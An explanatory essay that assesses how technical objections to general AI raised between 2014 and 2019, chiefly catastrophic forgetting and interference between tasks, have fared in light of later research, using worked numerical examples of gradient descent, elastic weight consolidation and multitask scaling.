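# Technical objections to near-term general AI, 2014 to 2019, and how they fared

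## Who raised the objections, and how to score them

Deep learning is a way of making software by training artificial neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples. It spread quickly after 2012, when one such network set a new record at naming the objects in photographs. By 2016 it had produced usable speech recognition, better machine translation and a program that beat one of the world's best Go players. There was much disagreement about whether it could also lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), very roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability. Between 2014 and 2019 several researchers, most of whom built these systems for a living, named specific technical faults that they thought kept general AI a long way off.

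Two of the best-known complaints came out of a single meeting. On 22 and 23 September 2016 more than 500 people attended the Deep Learning Summit in London, by the count of its organiser, RE•WORK. The technology site The Verge covered it the following month in *These are three of the biggest problems facing today's AI* (2016). Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Sheffield who had also joined Amazon, complained that deep learning needs far more data than a person does. Raia Hadsell, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said that no existing network or method could handle several unrelated tasks. A system that learned Atari games one after another forgot the earlier ones, and a system that tried to learn them together ran into interference between their rules. General AI would have to learn many tasks, she said, "but we can't even learn multiple games". (The third problem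 in the article was that nobody could see why a network gave the answer it did.)

Both speakers worked in the field they were criticizing. Hadsell had joined DeepMind in 2014 and was working on remedies for the forgetting she described, according to CERN's short biography, *Hadsell, Raia*. Lawrence had set out his case that March in *Deep Learning, Pachinko, and James Watt* (Lawrence, 2016), which compared deep learning with Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712. The engine burned so much coal that it was practical only at coalfields. Lawrence likened the big internet companies, with their abundant data, to those coalfields, and argued that medicine would never have enough cases of a rare disease for deep learning. James Watt later doubled the engine's efficiency with a separate condenser, and Lawrence thought machine learning needed a comparable invention. The Verge reported that this could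 take another 60 years, but did not make clear whether the figure was Lawrence's own.

Three written critiques supply much of the rest, and their authors differ considerably in how far they committed themselves. The most careful is by Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) collected failures from one branch of the field, learning by trial and error, and openly left out most of the successes in the papers he cited. He wrote that he believed the method could work, listed ways it might, and told anyone with a problem to solve to ask him again in a few years.

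Gary Marcus came from a different discipline, cognitive science. He was then at New York University, though he had also run a research team at a machine-learning start-up. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) lists ten concerns, nine of them with "thus far" in the heading. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several and combine it with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs manipulate explicit rules and facts. His conclusion was firmer than his headings. He argued that deep learning had no general way to handle cases unlike its training data, so researchers would have to look elsewhere to reach general AI.

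François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote Keras, a library for building neural networks, is the least guarded of the three. In *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), he wrote that deep learning models could not do programming, long-term planning or anything else that requires reasoning, "no matter how much data you throw at them". Even he referred to "current" techniques a few lines earlier.

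Marcus thanked Chollet for comments on his draft and cited Chollet's book in support. Marcus and Irpan both relied on a paper by Henderson and colleagues about erratic results in trial-and-error learning. The three critics' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula, arranged in layers of small units called neurons. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, one for every incoming connection, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. In an image network, the early layers come to detect edges and the later ones faces or whole objects (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The weights store what a network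 has learned. DeepFace, Facebook's face-recognition network, had more than 120 million weights.

To explain this to lay readers, Lawrence compared the network to a pinball machine. A ball drops past rows of pins and comes out somewhere at the bottom. The ball's starting position represents the photograph, the pins represent the weights, and the exit point represents the network's answer. Training shifts all the pins slightly, over and over, until the ball for each photograph comes out in the right place.

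The usual way to decide which way to shift them is *gradient descent*. Training starts from random weights. For each example, or small batch of examples, a formula called the loss, *L*, measures how far the network's answer lies from the right one. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight *w*, that is, how fast *L* would rise if that weight rose a little, and every weight takes a small step in the downhill direction:

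new *w* = old *w* − η × (slope of *L* with respect to *w*)

The learning rate, η, sets the step size. An algorithm called back-propagation computes the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass through the layers.

A network with a single weight shows the arithmetic. Suppose it multiplies its input by *w*, the input is 2, and the right answer is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the network's answer is 2. With squared error as the loss, *L* = (2*w* − 6)² = 16, and the slope is 4(2*w* − 6) = −16. A learning rate of 0.05 moves the weight to 1.8 and the answer to 3.6, and further steps bring *w* close to 3, which gives the right answer. A learning rate of 0.3 moves *w* to 5.8 and the answer to 11.6, which is further from 6 than before, and the error grows with every later step. The learning rate is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that someone chooses before training rather than one the network learns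 from data.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), unlike in that example, nobody supplies the right answer. The system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. One of Irpan's simpler cases is a simulated arm with two segments that has to touch a target. The reward rises as the tip gets closer, with a small deduction for effort. The *reward function* is the rule that calculates the reward from the system's behaviour. In 2016 a researcher normally wrote it by hand or, in a video game, used the score.

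### One network per task, and one model for many

The network that set the 2012 record in image recognition was still fairly representative of the systems of 2016. It had 60 million weights, and its makers trained it on roughly a million labelled photographs in about a thousand categories. Its last layer had only one unit for each category, so no amount of training would have enabled it to answer a question or translate a sentence.

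DeepMind's 2015 Atari system was less general than it looked. It used one design and one set of hyperparameters for 49 games, but it had to be trained separately on each game, and the weights did not carry over. Digital Trends reported that Hadsell told the audience at the London summit that a researcher might spend weeks or months training a system on one game and then have to start from scratch for the next. Image recognition was a partial exception, because engineers already took networks trained on one large collection of photographs and adapted them to other tasks. Irpan wished that RL had something similar.

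By 2026 that exception had become standard practice. According to Bengio and colleagues, a developer begins with *pretraining*, in which the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model mainly learns to predict the next piece of text, and since the right answer is already in the data, nobody has to label it. The developer then trains the network more briefly for particular uses, which is called *fine-tuning*. Some fine-tuning uses worked examples, and some is RL, with rewards from human ratings or from automatic checks on answers in mathematics and code. The result is one set of weights that can summarise a contract, write a program and describe a photograph. By early 2026, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

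Such a model can also learn a task without further training. A user might paste in three invoices with the correct expense code beside each, then a fourth without one, and the model supplies the missing code. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The examples are part of the model's input, so they affect its answer without changing its weights. The Atari system could learn only by changing its weights.

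Both kinds of system still consist of layers and weights and are trained by gradient descent. They differ in what the training covers, in what order, and in the layout of the network, since most general models now use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. These differences matter for judging the objections because many describe what happens when a network starts from random weights and learns one narrow task, and developers of general models seldom train a network that way.

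### Three parts and four verdicts

There is a precedent for marking old statements about AI. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, proposed a scheme for breaking such predictions down and classifying them, and tried out their methods on five well-known cases, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. Technical objections can make do with a simpler scheme. Most of them run three statements together:

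- The *observation* is what systems could not do at the time.
- The *forecast* is how long that would last, or what it would take to change it.
- The *blocking claim* is that the fault stood in the way of general AI.

Any of these can be right while the others are wrong, and some objections lack one of them. Hadsell's remarks contain a clear observation and blocking claim but hardly any forecast, since she spoke of what no method could do "right now". Lawrence made a conditional forecast that the trouble would last until somebody found a much more efficient way to learn.

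The difficulty behind the objection then receives one of four verdicts, on the evidence up to December 2026:

- *Solved*: systems now pass the original test in its original setting.
- *Reduced*: the difficulty is still measurable in its original setting, but is much smaller.
- *Bypassed*: systems gained the capability by a route on which the difficulty does not arise.
- *Standing*: the difficulty still limits the best systems.

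An invented objection shows how the parts relate. Suppose an engineer wrote in 2016: "Speech recognisers fail when two people talk at once. More training data will not fix this within ten years, and a machine that cannot follow a dinner conversation will never be generally intelligent." Suppose also that the best recogniser of the day got 60 per cent of the words wrong on the engineer's test recordings. The observation about overlapping speech was correct in 2016, whether or not recognisers later improved.

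If training on more recordings had cut the error to 3 per cent by 2025, about as good as a human listener, the forecast would be wrong and the difficulty would count as solved. If the error had fallen to 20 per cent, the difficulty would count as reduced. If the recordings were as hard as ever, but the software could follow the conversation because every phone on the table now picked up its owner's voice separately, the difficulty would count as bypassed. The engineer would have been right about the recordings but wrong that software would be unable to follow the dinner conversation. If the error were still near 60 per cent and no other route worked, the difficulty would stand.

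The blocking claim needs a different kind of evidence. Many people with poor hearing cannot follow two voices at once, and nobody doubts their general intelligence, so this claim looks weak under all four verdicts.

The engineer has one good reply, which is that if a new algorithm reduced the error, the forecast survives, because it was only about data. Real objections leave more room for this reply than the invented one does, because "thus far" and "current techniques" do not specify how much has to change before a technique counts as new. In *The Data Delusion*, the abstract of his London talk, Lawrence held that the underlying technology had hardly changed in twenty years and that the real advances had been in data and computing power. By that standard, a 2026 model might well count as the old technique on a larger scale. Someone who regards the transformer and pretraining as new inventions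 could reply that the critics asked for something new and got it. When a forecast's score depends on what counts as new, the fair course is to hold the objector to the words as written and give the score under both readings.

### Where the scoring is weak

Blocking claims are the hardest to score, because general AI has no agreed test. Hadsell asked for a system that can learn multiple tasks, Marcus for human-like flexibility with unfamiliar problems, and Chollet for adaptation to radically new situations from little or no new data. In the 2016 conference talk *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*, Rohrer acknowledged that the requirements were much debated and settled on whatever a person can observably do. A 2026 model that meets Hadsell's standard may fail Chollet's. The evidence can usually show at most that systems acquired some broad ability while the fault remained, which counts against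 the claim that the fault blocked that ability.

These five critics also set hardly any deadlines, apart from the 60 years in The Verge and Irpan's "few years". A forecast with no date can look steadily worse but cannot fail outright, so a reader can check only the condition attached to it, if there is one.

Any total also depends on which objections one lists and how finely one divides them. Marcus himself traced several of his ten concerns, including the need for data and the poor transfer to new situations, to a single underlying problem with generalisation, so one reader could count several failures or successes where another would count one. A list of checkable objections also probably overrepresents difficulties that shrank, because an objection has to be fairly precise for anyone to check it ten years later, and a precise objection gives engineers something definite to work on.

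## Networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones

Raia Hadsell's remark about games is easy to test by training a network on one Atari game until it plays well, training it on a second, and then testing it on the first. In 2016, the network would have lost its skill at the first game. Researchers call this effect *catastrophic forgetting*, and the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen had reported it in much smaller networks in 1989. It prevents *continual learning*, which means learning from a stream of new experience while keeping what was learned before.

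A network spreads each thing it learns over many weights, so different things end up sharing them. *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, a review of the problem in brains and machines, attributes forgetting to this sharing. It also lists two ways to reduce forgetting that researchers had found long before 2016. These were using larger networks and mixing old material in with the new, and both turned out to matter a great deal.

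### Why the second task erases the first

A network with one weight can show how this happens. Suppose task A has the loss (*w* − 1)² and task B has the loss (*w* + 1)². Training on A brings *w* to 1 and A's loss to 0. When training switches to B, the slope of B's loss at *w* = 1 is 4, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves *w* to 0.6 on the first step and to 0.28 on the second. Eventually *w* settles at −1, where B's loss is 0 and A's is 4. Nothing keeps *w* near 1, because each step depends only on the loss for the current examples, which all come from B.

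With a single weight, the two tasks conflict, and the best compromise is *w* = 0, where each loss is 1. A real network has millions of weights, and usually some setting of them does well on both tasks, but training on B alone will tend to miss it. Suppose we add a second weight, *v*, that A does not use, and let B's loss be (*w* + *v* + 1)². Now *w* = 1 and *v* = −2 gives zero loss on both tasks. But if gradient descent on B starts from *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, it moves both weights by equal amounts, because B's loss has the same slope for each. It stops at *w* = 0 and *v* = −1, where B's loss is 0 but A's has risen from 0 to 1.

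### Remedies of the time

Hadsell's group at DeepMind had published one remedy three months before the London talk. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) gave each task its own network, called a column. Once a column has learned its task, its weights stay fixed, so the task cannot be forgotten. A new column with random weights then learns the next task. Each layer of the new column receives the output of the layer below it in its own column and in every earlier column, so it can reuse any features that help. In the two-weight example, this method would fix *w* at 1 and train only *v*.

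The columns also transferred some skill to new tasks. On versions of Pong with flipped, noisy or rescaled pictures, a two-column network averaged 209 per cent of the score that a fresh network achieved over the same training. Fine-tuning a network that already played another version averaged 181 per cent. On twelve other Atari games the two approaches scored about the same, at 132 and 133 per cent. The columns' advantage there was that they kept the old skill, which fine-tuning destroyed.

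The system needs a new column for each game, so it keeps growing, although Rusu and colleagues found that each new column used only a fraction of its capacity. Hadsell acknowledged in *These are three of the biggest problems facing today’s AI* that a growing chain of networks ends up "too large to be tractable". Someone also has to tell the system which game it is playing so that it can pick the right column.

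In *replay*, a simpler method, the trainer stores examples of the old task and mixes them into training on the new one. In the two-weight example, steps on A keep pulling *w* back to 1 while steps on B push *v* down, and the weights end at the setting that suits both tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, accepted that mixing prevents forgetting but thought it impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the store of old examples would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

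Their own proposal, which came out three months after the talk with Hadsell as its last author, was *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC). It ties each weight to its old value with a spring, and makes the spring stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. While the network trains on B, it minimises

loss on B + the sum over all weights *i* of (λ/2) × *F*ᵢ × (*w*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²

Here *a*ᵢ is the value of weight *i* at the end of training on A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The stiffness *F*ᵢ is the Fisher information. Near the minimum of A's loss, it equals the second derivative of the loss with respect to weight *i*, so it measures how sharply the loss rises when that weight moves.

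In the one-weight example, the second derivative of (*w* − 1)² is 2, so the penalty is λ(*w* − 1)² and training on B ends at *w* = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). With λ = 1, *w* is 0 and both losses are 1. With λ = 3, *w* is 0.5, and the loss is 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. When no other weight is free to change, EWC can only trade loss on one task for loss on the other. It does much better with two weights. A does not use *v*, so *v* has a stiffness of zero and moves freely to −2 while *w* stays at 1, and both tasks end with no loss.

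Equal springs on both weights would not achieve this, because they would hold *v* back as firmly as *w*. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same problem in a real network trained on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. With equal springs, the network retained much of the first task but could not learn the second properly, whereas with EWC it learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

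They then ran Hadsell's experiment on sets of ten Atari games. Each game counted for 1 point at human level or above and 0 at random play, so the maximum total was 10. With plain training the total stayed below 1, because the network could never play more than one game well at any given time. With EWC it learned several games, but it did not match ten separate networks. The system also had help from a component that identified the current game, a few weights reserved for each game, and a schedule that returned to the same games several times. The group thought the method's most likely weakness was that it underestimated how much some weights mattered.

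### How large models avoided the problem

These remedies all assume that tasks arrive one at a time. The developers of general models mostly avoided this by collecting the text first and shuffling it, so that French, chemistry and Python appear together throughout pretraining and none of them becomes an old task. This is in effect replay on an enormous scale, with all the data available from the start.

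John Carmack, the programmer known for the games Doom and Quake, now works on AI at his own company, Keen Technologies. In the company's *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), he compares pretraining to throwing everything in a blender. He points out that each training step uses a batch of millions of random samples, and argues that such huge batches are necessary. He says a language model that read its library in order would forget each book while reading the next, even with unlimited time. If he is right, these networks are as prone to forgetting as the old ones, and mixing the training data only avoids the conditions that cause it.

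*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes deployed models as largely static. Their weights mostly stay fixed after release, and a model whose weights never change cannot overwrite what it has learned. New information goes into the model's input instead. For example, an assistant that works on a company's software can write a note that the tests need a particular setting, and the program around the model adds the note to the model's input in the next session.

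One step is still sequential, because fine-tuning comes after pretraining. Fine-tuning could in principle erase general knowledge, and many laboratory studies had suggested that it would. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested almost 30 commonly used combinations of model and training method. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the extra training and wrongly after it, and corrected for lucky guesses. They did not rely on average scores because these can hide losses, since a model that forgets one president and learns another scores the same as before.

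Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far below what the earlier studies implied, and larger models tended to forget less. But models forgot more about culture than about most other subjects, and one model specialised in mathematics got worse in many areas. Some of the losses may also be failures to elicit knowledge that is still in the model. For example, a model specialised in coding might answer a question about a president and then continue into computer code.

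### Changing the weights after all

A model whose weights stay fixed does not improve with use. Several groups have therefore returned to studying how to train a finished model further without damaging its existing abilities, and how much damage occurs depends partly on the kind of training.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two standard kinds of fine-tuning: supervised training on worked examples from elsewhere, and RL on the model's own answers. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. When both kinds of model were equally good at the new task, the RL models had kept nearly all their earlier ability, while the supervised models had lost a good deal of it. A model that controls a robot showed the same pattern.

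A made-up example suggests why. Suppose a question has two good answers, and the model already gives one of them 60 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent of the time. During RL, the model mostly produces the common answer, and rewarding it makes it a little more common. A supervised example may contain the rare answer, and training the model to reproduce it then requires a much larger change. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another, between the fine-tuned and original models on the new task. It predicted forgetting well, with a single curve across training methods accounting for 96 per cent of the variation in a small image network and 71 per cent in the language models. When they built a supervised data set for the image network that kept the divergence as small as possible, training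 on it caused even less forgetting than RL. The benefit therefore comes from the answers that the model trains on, and RL is one convenient way to get suitable ones.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached much the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen language models of up to 8 billion weights. In most cases, forgetting hardly changed when they removed the penalty that RL often includes for straying from the original model, so the penalty does not seem to explain why RL forgets less. The source of the training answers did matter. Supervised training still caused forgetting when the model had generated all the answers once, at the outset. Generating fresh answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, and took less computation than full RL.

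Both groups trained each model on only one new task. Hadsell's problem concerns a sequence of tasks, which Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested with simulated robot arms in *Simple Recipe Works*. Their models take in a camera picture and a written instruction and output movements. The researchers trained them with RL on one manipulation task after another and did nothing to protect the old skills. Forgetting stayed below 2 per cent, and the model still retained its skills well over a sequence of 30 tasks. On a set of tasks about spatial arrangement, average success rose from 57 to 81 per cent, against 86 per cent for a model trained on all the tasks together. With EWC added, it reached only 66 per cent. There was little forgetting for EWC to prevent, and its penalty on changing weights hindered learning.

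The result depends on three things, and removing any one of them brought the old problem back. The table gives the figures for the spatial tasks. "Low-rank updates" refers to LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged during training and learns a much smaller set of adjustments to them, here about 100 million numbers for a model with 7 billion weights.

| Training set-up | Average success at the end | Forgetting |
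|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained model, RL, low-rank updates | 81.2% | 0.3% |
| Supervised examples in place of RL | 29.9% | 78.7% |
| Small network (12 million weights) in place of the large model | 13.1% | 11.4% |
| All weights updated, without the low-rank limit | 7.3% | 40.9% |

The small network's 11.4 per cent makes it look better than it was, because its success rate on these tasks was about 67 per cent before the sequence began. Hu and colleagues explain the benefit of size with geometry. With billions of weights, two random directions are almost certainly close to perpendicular, so a step that helps the new task barely affects the old ones. In the earlier example's terms, a large network has many weights like *v*. Using the same Fisher information as EWC, they estimated the interference at 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

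This is the best evidence that sequential training can work, but the setup differs considerably from Hadsell's experiment. The instruction identifies the task for the model. The tasks share a robot and a set of movements, and the model could already do more than half of the tasks at the start. Ten Atari games have far less in common, and a network that starts from random weights has no earlier skills to build on.

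The low-rank limit does not reliably prevent forgetting either. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a fairly small language model on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less than ordinary training and forgot more. They almost eliminated forgetting with a new form of replay that needs no stored data. They had the model generate text resembling its training data, then penalised any change in its predictions on that text. This largely answers the 2016 objection to replay, at least for models that can generate such text.

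They also found a limit that no method removes. A very small model that had trained on 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight had no spare capacity, so it could improve its Spanish only by losing some English. This could matter in practice, since they report that developers train some small commercial models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight.

Another option is to split learning between the model's weights and its context. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues put task-specific lessons into the model's instructions and let the weights change slowly. Their models drifted up to 70 per cent less from the original than models trained with RL alone, and kept learning new tasks after those models had stalled.

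### Where the difficulty remains

The clearest recent testimony on Hadsell's original setting comes from Carmack, whose company, Keen Technologies, works on agents that learn Atari games from the screen as they play. His standard is that an agent should become good at one game, spend millions of steps on others, and then regain its old level very quickly when it returns to the first. According to his notes, the agent instead restarts the old game at close to random play, though it relearns the game faster than the first time, so something must survive in the weights. He describes this as the general state of the field, not the result of one experiment, but he has spent years on this problem and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

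Computers can now store terabytes of old play, so Carmack does not think storage is the obstacle. But an RL agent learning from recordings cannot try out its new ideas, and its estimates can drift into what he calls a "coherent fantasy". Replay is therefore harder for a game-playing agent than for a language model. He also considers it cheating to tell the agent which game it is playing, a rule that progressive networks and the robot models would both break. He proposed a benchmark that cycles through a set of games and counts only the scores from the last cycle.

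Language models that rely on context have a different weakness when they have to learn on the job. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests for it with 301 problems in six series: fixing a shared body of code, mapping radio signals, estimating patients' survival, querying a database, playing poker against a predictable opponent and forecasting furniture sales. Each series has a hidden regularity that a system can pick up only by working through the problems. In the database series, the system answers 40 questions about product reviews and scores higher for using fewer of the 15 exploratory queries allowed. The tables have obscure names, and some store prices in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so part of what the system has learned becomes false.

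The main measure, *gain*, compares a system with itself. The same system also attempts every problem with its memory wiped, and

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25 per cent, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. Measuring gain this way avoids crediting a strong model for what it already knew.

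Claude Sonnet 4.6, simply given the whole history in its context, gained the most, at 25.4 per cent. Special memory systems mostly did worse. One called ACE, which maintains a written playbook, gained 8.6 per cent at the highest cost, about $63 a run. Even the leading system learned clearly on only some of the series, such as sales and radio signals, and hardly at all on poker, code or patient survival. A common failure was to settle on a wrong assumption early and keep it despite feedback. Asawa and colleagues also measured how much a system carried over to the first problem after each change of conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing useful.

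In late November 2026 the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same twelve systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the top gain, 24.1 per cent, both with plain context and inside the coding tool Claude Code. The newest models on the list date from spring 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra appear on other Snorkel AI leaderboards but not on this one, so it does not show how well the best current models learn from experience. It also has no human score yet for comparison. None of the twelve systems updates its weights, so the benchmark provides evidence about working around forgetting but little about forgetting itself.

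Other work from 2026 on memory outside the weights has similar results. In *SCLATE* (2026), a platform for training and testing agents over many sessions, every memory set-up scored better than no memory, but adding a specialised memory system to the agent's own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a more worrying result. When a model keeps rewriting and condensing its own notes, they help at first, then help less, and eventually leave it worse off than having no notes. This looks rather like catastrophic forgetting, except that the model overwrites text instead of weights.

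Keeping the full history avoids the rewriting, but the model then has to process an ever longer input. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) criticizes Continual Learning Bench for using series too short to reveal this growth in processing. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) describes a component that chooses among five kinds of memory before each problem, which suggests that no single kind has proved good enough.

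### How the objection scores

Hadsell's observation was accurate for networks of a fixed size. Control runs by Kirkpatrick and colleagues confirmed it within months, with a total score below 1 out of 10. It did not apply to progressive networks, which already existed and did not forget.

She made no forecast. The EWC paper comes closest to making one when it calls the lack of algorithms for continual learning a key barrier to general AI, which implies that progress would have to wait for them. If that means algorithms designed to protect old tasks, the forecast was wrong about breadth, which came from shuffled data and larger networks. Someone who counts large-scale pretraining as the missing algorithm could call the forecast right, although the paper already says that mixing the data prevents forgetting and calls for a different solution.

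The claim that forgetting would block general AI has fared worst. Forgetting did not prevent single networks from gaining the range of skills that Hadsell asked for, although sequential training can still make them forget. People still debate a narrower claim in 2026, that a system which cannot keep learning after its release falls short of general intelligence.

Forgetting has been *bypassed* as an obstacle to having many skills in one network, but it is still *standing* as an obstacle to learning new things one after another. The robot result comes closest to changing the second verdict. An agent that could still play its first Atari game after months on others, without being told which game it was playing, would change it.

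## One network cannot learn several tasks at once

Mixing the training data prevents forgetting, but Hadsell also complained of *task interference* between games, where a network does worse at one task because it is training on others at the same time. DeepMind's 2015 Atari system avoided this by training separately on each game.

She also proposed something like a test in *These are three of the biggest problems facing today's AI*, saying that no network in the world, and no method "right now", could learn to "identify objects and images, play Space Invaders, and listen to music".

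### Why tasks pull against each other

The last section's one-weight example had losses (*w* − 1)² and (*w* + 1)². If the network's output is *w*, task A is to output 1 and task B is to output −1. Joint training follows the sum of the two slopes. At *w* = 0, A's slope is −2 and B's is +2, so they cancel and *w* stays at 0, a compromise that leaves both losses at 1. Researchers call this *gradient conflict* because any step that helps one task harms the other.

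A second weight, *v*, removed the conflict in the last section because only B used it. This requires the network's input to indicate which task it is doing. Suppose the network receives an extra input, *x*, which is 0 for A and 1 for B, and its output is *w* + *vx*. Then *w* = 1 and *v* = −2 gives the right answer on both tasks. Without *x*, the output would be *w* + *v* in both cases, and no setting could make that both 1 and −1. The network therefore needs enough capacity for both tasks and enough context to distinguish them. In Atari games, the screen usually provides that context, since Pong and Space Invaders look very different.

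Tasks can also interfere when one has too much weight in the joint loss. If B's loss is multiplied by 100, joint training settles near *w* = −0.98. The network then performs B almost perfectly, but A's loss is 3.92, nearly as bad as if the network had trained on B alone. The size and frequency of rewards vary enormously between Atari games, so some games can dominate training.

### Ten games in one network before the talk

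Hadsell's own group had already trained one network to play ten games. They described it in *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015), which appeared ten months before the talk and lists Hadsell as last author. The group first trained a separate teacher network on each game, then recorded the screens from its play and the value it assigned to every possible move. A single student network, four times the size of one teacher, learned from these recordings to reproduce the teachers' preferences. With this method, called *distillation*, the student doesn't have to discover good play by trial and error.

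The student averaged 89 per cent of its teachers' scores and beat them on five of the ten games. Its worst result was 32 per cent, on Space Invaders. Interference between games may not fully explain this, because students that learned only Space Invaders also fell short. One with a quarter of the teacher's weights reached 79 per cent of the teacher's score, and one with about 4 per cent of the weights reached 21 per cent.

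Joint training by RL did much worse than distillation. On three games, the jointly trained network reached 84 per cent of the separate networks' level, while a distilled student of the same size reached 117 per cent. On ten games, preliminary runs of joint training mostly failed to beat chance. Rusu and colleagues suspected that the ways of playing different games interfered with each other, that the games' reward scales differed, and that this kind of RL was generally unstable.

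Hadsell's remark about multiple games was therefore too strong if it meant that one network could not play several of them, but fair if it was about learning them together from play. The distilled student's task was also made easier by a separate output layer for each game and a label indicating which layer to use.

### From 57 games to 604 tasks

Two years after the talk, joint RL on Atari worked. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one network on 57 games at once. PopArt keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns (total future rewards) in each game. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so every game has a similar influence on the weights. PopArt raised the median score across the games from 60 to 111, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player 100. Once trained, the network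 had to identify the game from the screen.

Those runs also clipped the rewards, a common technique that already makes reward sizes somewhat more similar across games. Without clipping, the median was 0.3 for the ordinary method and 107 with PopArt. Much of the conflict between games therefore seems to have come from their different scoring systems rather than their different rules, and scoring differences are far easier to fix. Because these figures are medians, results could still have been poor on many individual games.

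In 2019 Google trained its T5 text model with a short label before each input, such as "translate English to German", to supply the context for the task. Every answer was also text, so translation, summarising and question answering could share the whole network, with no separate output layers.

DeepMind extended this idea to images and actions with Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion weights. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) turned words, image patches, button presses and robot joint movements into one kind of sequence. They trained Gato to imitate specialist agents on 604 control tasks, alongside text and captioned images. A short recording of the task at the start of the input showed Gato what to do. Gato reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 of the tasks. The same weights could also caption photographs, hold basic conversations and stack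 blocks with a real robot arm.

Training on many tasks seems to have made Gato worse at Atari. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, not including Space Invaders, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Atari made up about a fifth of Gato's training mix, so some of the gap may come from less practice rather than from interference between tasks.

Reed and colleagues also found *negative transfer*, where earlier training on other material makes a new task harder to learn. They kept four tasks out of the training data and taught them to a smaller version of Gato. Earlier training on text and images alone slowed its learning of a simulated assembly task. On the Atari game Boxing, a network with random weights seemed to learn better than any pretrained one, perhaps because the game looks unlike the other training data. On the other two tasks, earlier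 training on all the remaining data helped.

Gato had no direct successor for some years. The writer Gwern Branwen, in a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, blames the success of ChatGPT, after which Google merged its AI laboratories and told DeepMind to concentrate on a competing language model. If that is right, the reasons were commercial, and the gap is weak evidence that the method had reached a limit.

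### Whether interference shrinks with size

*Low Precision Policy Distillation with Application to Low-Power, Real-time Sensation-Cognition-Action Loop* (2018) repeated the distillation experiment with small, simplified networks and found that learning several games together somewhat reduced performance. The loss was smaller in larger networks but did not disappear.

Translation offers a cleaner test, because researchers can hold the data fixed and change only the size of the model. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, compared models that only translated between English and one other language with models of the same size that learned several languages. They measured interference as the relative increase in loss. English–Spanish made up 15 million of 75 million sentence pairs in one comparison, with these results:

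| Weights in the model | Effect of the other languages on English–Spanish |
|---|---|
| 11 million | Severe interference |
| 44 million | Severe interference |
| 176 million | No interference |
| 705 million | Clear benefit |

The number of other languages, and how closely they resembled Spanish, mattered surprisingly little. Shaham and colleagues suspect that some earlier reports of severe interference came from a poor choice of the hyperparameter that controls how often training draws on the rarer languages.

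The same pattern appears with more dissimilar material. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments with text, speech, images, code and molecules. They fitted this formula to models that trained on two kinds of data:

joint loss = average of the two separate losses − *C* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the amount of training data. *C* is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other, and the last two terms are the penalty for sharing one network. *C* is fixed while the penalties shrink as *N* and *D* grow, so if *C* is above zero, a large enough model must benefit from the mixture.

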